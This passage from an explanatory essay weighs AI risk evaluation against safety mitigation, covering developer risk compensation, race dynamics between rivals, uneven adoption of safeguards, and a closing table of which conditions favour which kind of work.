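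The answer depends heavily on whether companies will notice a problem by themselves before deployment. One commenter found much of Dai's logic in a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who looks for problems that AI companies aren't yet working on. Many technical researchers expect companies to notice such problems in the next few years, as models become more capable. If so, it is better to have a solution ready than to spend years persuading people of something they will soon find out. Dai expects leaders to keep missing certain philosophical problems until deployment, so he thinks persuading them is urgent. Both sides could be right about different problems.

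Dai agreed with one commenter that the most important illegible problem may be a general one: leaders probably don't realise that they shouldn't base decisions on the legible problems alone. A safety margin for unknown dangers would help. In the example, if the developer had added 20 in 10,000 for problems it hadn't thought of, it would still have put the risk at 20 after solving the visible problem. It would then have withheld the system even though nobody had found the hidden one.

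### Wentworth's suspicion

The alignment researcher John Wentworth largely agrees with Dai's conclusion but distrusts the argument for it. He worries that progress on legible problems makes the illegible ones worse, and this concerns him more than the risk that people will become overconfident. His main example is training on human feedback. If he is right, the harm doesn't depend on how leaders respond.

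Wentworth is suspicious of any argument that people shouldn't make a clear improvement because others will respond badly to it. The usual answer is that "good things are good", or that people should solve the bad response instead, though he doesn't fully endorse these answers.

Dai answered that the familiar case against making AI more capable has the same form, because a more capable AI also does harm only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it. People who build such systems can also say that good things are good, since everyone eventually wants AI that is both capable and safe. Wentworth thought capabilities research was different because it directly builds a dangerous thing. Dai pointed to theoretical advances that help others build more capable AI but don't directly build anything.

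Dai's answer shows that people can't dismiss an argument merely because it involves a bad response. But it doesn't show that the response is large, and people could have used the same reasoning against seat belts. The studies of drivers mostly found that drivers' responses offset only part of the safety gain. Unlike a driver, however, a developer might get no warning before its first catastrophe. Developers can also build a model without understanding it, so they may learn little about the remaining faults by fixing the ones they know about. Some suspicion of Dai's argument seems fair, but the record of other industries isn't enough to reject it.

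### When a result changes nothing

Mitigation is clearly better if the developer would release the system whatever the tests showed, because only mitigation can then lower the risk.

Most real cases are less extreme, and there the choice depends on a few quantities. Take a system that the developer is about to release because it underestimates the risk. A test has a chance *t* of showing that the risk is over the line, and the developer has a chance *h* of acting on that. A mitigation removes a share *f* of the risk, and the developer gives back a share *c* of this gain by deploying something more capable. The test lowers the expected risk by more if

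*t* × *h* > *f* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose the true risk is 20 in 10,000. If the test finds the danger half the time and the developer acts on half of the alarming results, the risk taken falls to 15. A filter that removes three quarters of the danger would also bring it to 15 if the developer gave back two thirds of the gain, and would lower it further if the developer gave back less. If the developer gives back the whole gain from any mitigation, a test that sometimes stops a release lowers risk more. Any mitigation lowers risk more than testing when *h* is zero, as long as the developer doesn't give back the whole gain.

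Nobody has measured *c* for AI developers, and *h* probably depends on the problem. But under the formula, a different estimate of either could change which kind of work someone favours. Someone who thinks developers are barely holding back should expect a low *c* and a low *h*, and both strengthen the case for mitigation.

Rivals can make *h* matter less. In an essay on restraint, Carlsmith imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if the first country wins, 60 per cent if its rival wins, and 10 per cent if neither rushes.

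If an alarming test result persuades only the first country to stop, the risk rises from 50 to 60 per cent, because the less safe rival gets there first. If it persuades both, the risk falls to 10 per cent. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why a result that rivals can check for themselves may be worth far more than a private one. Carlsmith also argues that, contrary to a common assumption, racing isn't always the best choice for each side. A country that expects its rival to hold back may prefer to hold back too, because it doesn't want to die.

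A developer can also hold back on its own. If it has a lead, it can use that time to work on safety, but only until its competitors catch up. It can drop out of the race, but the others will keep creating the danger. Carlsmith therefore wants governments and companies to build the ability to slow down together, in case stronger evidence of danger appears.

But he disagrees with people who would give up technical safety research and campaign almost entirely for restraint. Restraint is useful largely because it gives researchers time to make AI safe, so someone has to do that research. He thinks it is extremely worthwhile even if alignment turns out to be difficult, especially work on making automated safety researchers trustworthy.

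### What safety research tells developers

A commenter replying to Trammell argued that AI developers may never hold back enough for compensation to matter. If they do hold back that much, safety research done now could make them less careful. But the commenter thought the greatest danger would then come from the most optimistic developer, and that much technical safety research reduces this danger by giving everyone a similar picture of the risks. Such research could therefore be valuable even if developers compensated for the whole safety gain.

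In the earlier example of five developers with independent errors, the chance that at least one of them releases a system over the line is 80 per cent. Suppose new research makes systems safer, and all five use the whole gain to build more capable ones, so that the true risk stays the same. Suppose they also learn enough from the research to halve their errors on the logarithmic scale. Each developer's chance of wrongly releasing a system then falls from 27 to 11 per cent, and the chance that at least one does so falls to about 45 per cent. If each release adds its own danger, the risk taken falls by more than half.

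This works only if the shared picture is reasonably accurate and doesn't just lead all five to make the same error. The commenter's point is still good, and it makes the choice between the two kinds of work less stark. A researcher who tries to remove deception from a model usually has to measure how often it deceives people.

Trammell welcomed the reply. He wrote that if most safety research already acts more like evaluation than like his model of pure safety work, then concern about compensation "can just be an argument for making sure it stays that way". He also added to his introduction that he didn't know whether the effect was a big deal for AI.

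Another commenter questioned why developers and safety researchers would disagree about deployment, since they seemed to want much the same things and to differ mainly over how likely a catastrophe was. Trammell thought their values differed too, because some people care mostly about the next few decades and others about the very long run, but he accepted that beliefs could be the bigger difference. The more of the disagreement comes from beliefs, the more measurement can reduce it, because a test can correct a developer's estimate of the risk but can't make the developer care more about other people's losses.

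### Uneven adoption

Safety work can also change which developer is ahead. According to a 2026 argument, unregulated companies adopt new safeguards only if they want to. Careful companies adopt them and slow down, so reckless companies that don't adopt them pull ahead. Even a small lead then grows, because more capable AI attracts investment and helps to build its successors. On this view, the leading company is most reckless when safety research is strong and regulation is weak.

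Suppose a cautious developer would accept a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and a reckless one would accept 40 per cent, and whichever gets ahead determines the outcome.

| What happens | Chance the cautious developer leads | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| No new safety work | 60% | 22% |
| Only the cautious developer adopts a safeguard that halves its risk, and it slows down | 40% | 26% |
| It adopts the same safeguard without slowing down | 60% | 19% |
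| Both adopt the safeguard and slow down equally | 60% | 11% |
| Only the cautious developer runs a long test, which slows it down and changes nothing else | 40% | 28% |

The safeguard halves the cautious developer's risk but raises overall risk, because the slowdown gives the lead to the other developer. The safeguard would have lowered overall risk if the cautious developer's chance of leading had stayed above about 51 per cent.

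The argument's proponent warned in the original version that its weakest step is the claim that caution slows companies down much. Some safety work speeds them up. Training on human feedback, for example, made models more useful, so companies had good reason to adopt it. The argument also counts against measurement as much as mitigation (see the last row), because careful developers are the most likely to run long evaluations and act on them. It is a case for rules that apply to everyone, and its proponent would ideally fund policy work without cutting research.

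In the Safety-Performance Tradeoff model, mitigations help most at companies that care least about safety, but those companies are also the least likely to adopt anything that takes time or money. They are most likely to adopt safeguards that take little of either and that improve the product or are required by law.

### Which conditions favour which work

For a single developer, which kind of work lowers risk more depends on whether the line limits what it deploys, whether it overestimates or underestimates the risk, what it would do by default, and whether it can adjust the capability of what it deploys. The table compares the kinds of work only by the risk taken, except where it lists other benefits.

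| Condition | Work favoured | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The line doesn't bind, because the developer would release whatever the tests showed | Mitigation | A bad result changes nothing, but a filter makes the released system safer |
| The line doesn't bind, because even the true risk is below it, and capability is fixed | Mitigation | The developer releases the same system either way, and mitigation lowers its risk |
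| The line binds, the estimate is too low and capability is adjustable | Measurement | The developer turns any mitigation into capability, but a corrected estimate makes it deploy less |
| The line binds, the estimate is accurate and capability is adjustable | Neither lowers the risk, but mitigation has other benefits | Risk returns to the line, and people get more capability |
| The line binds, the estimate is too high and capability is adjustable | Mitigation | Correcting the estimate raises the risk, while mitigation adds capability and leaves the risk where it is |
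| The default is to release, the estimate is too low and capability is fixed | Measurement if it is likely to stop the release, otherwise mitigation | A withheld system adds no risk, but a result that leaves the decision unchanged removes none |
| The default is to hold, and the estimate leaves out hidden dangers | Measurement that reveals them | Solving only the visible dangers could lead the developer to release a system with the hidden ones still in it |
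| The default is to hold, and the estimate is accurate or too high | Neither | The risk taken is already zero, and either kind of work can only lead to a release |
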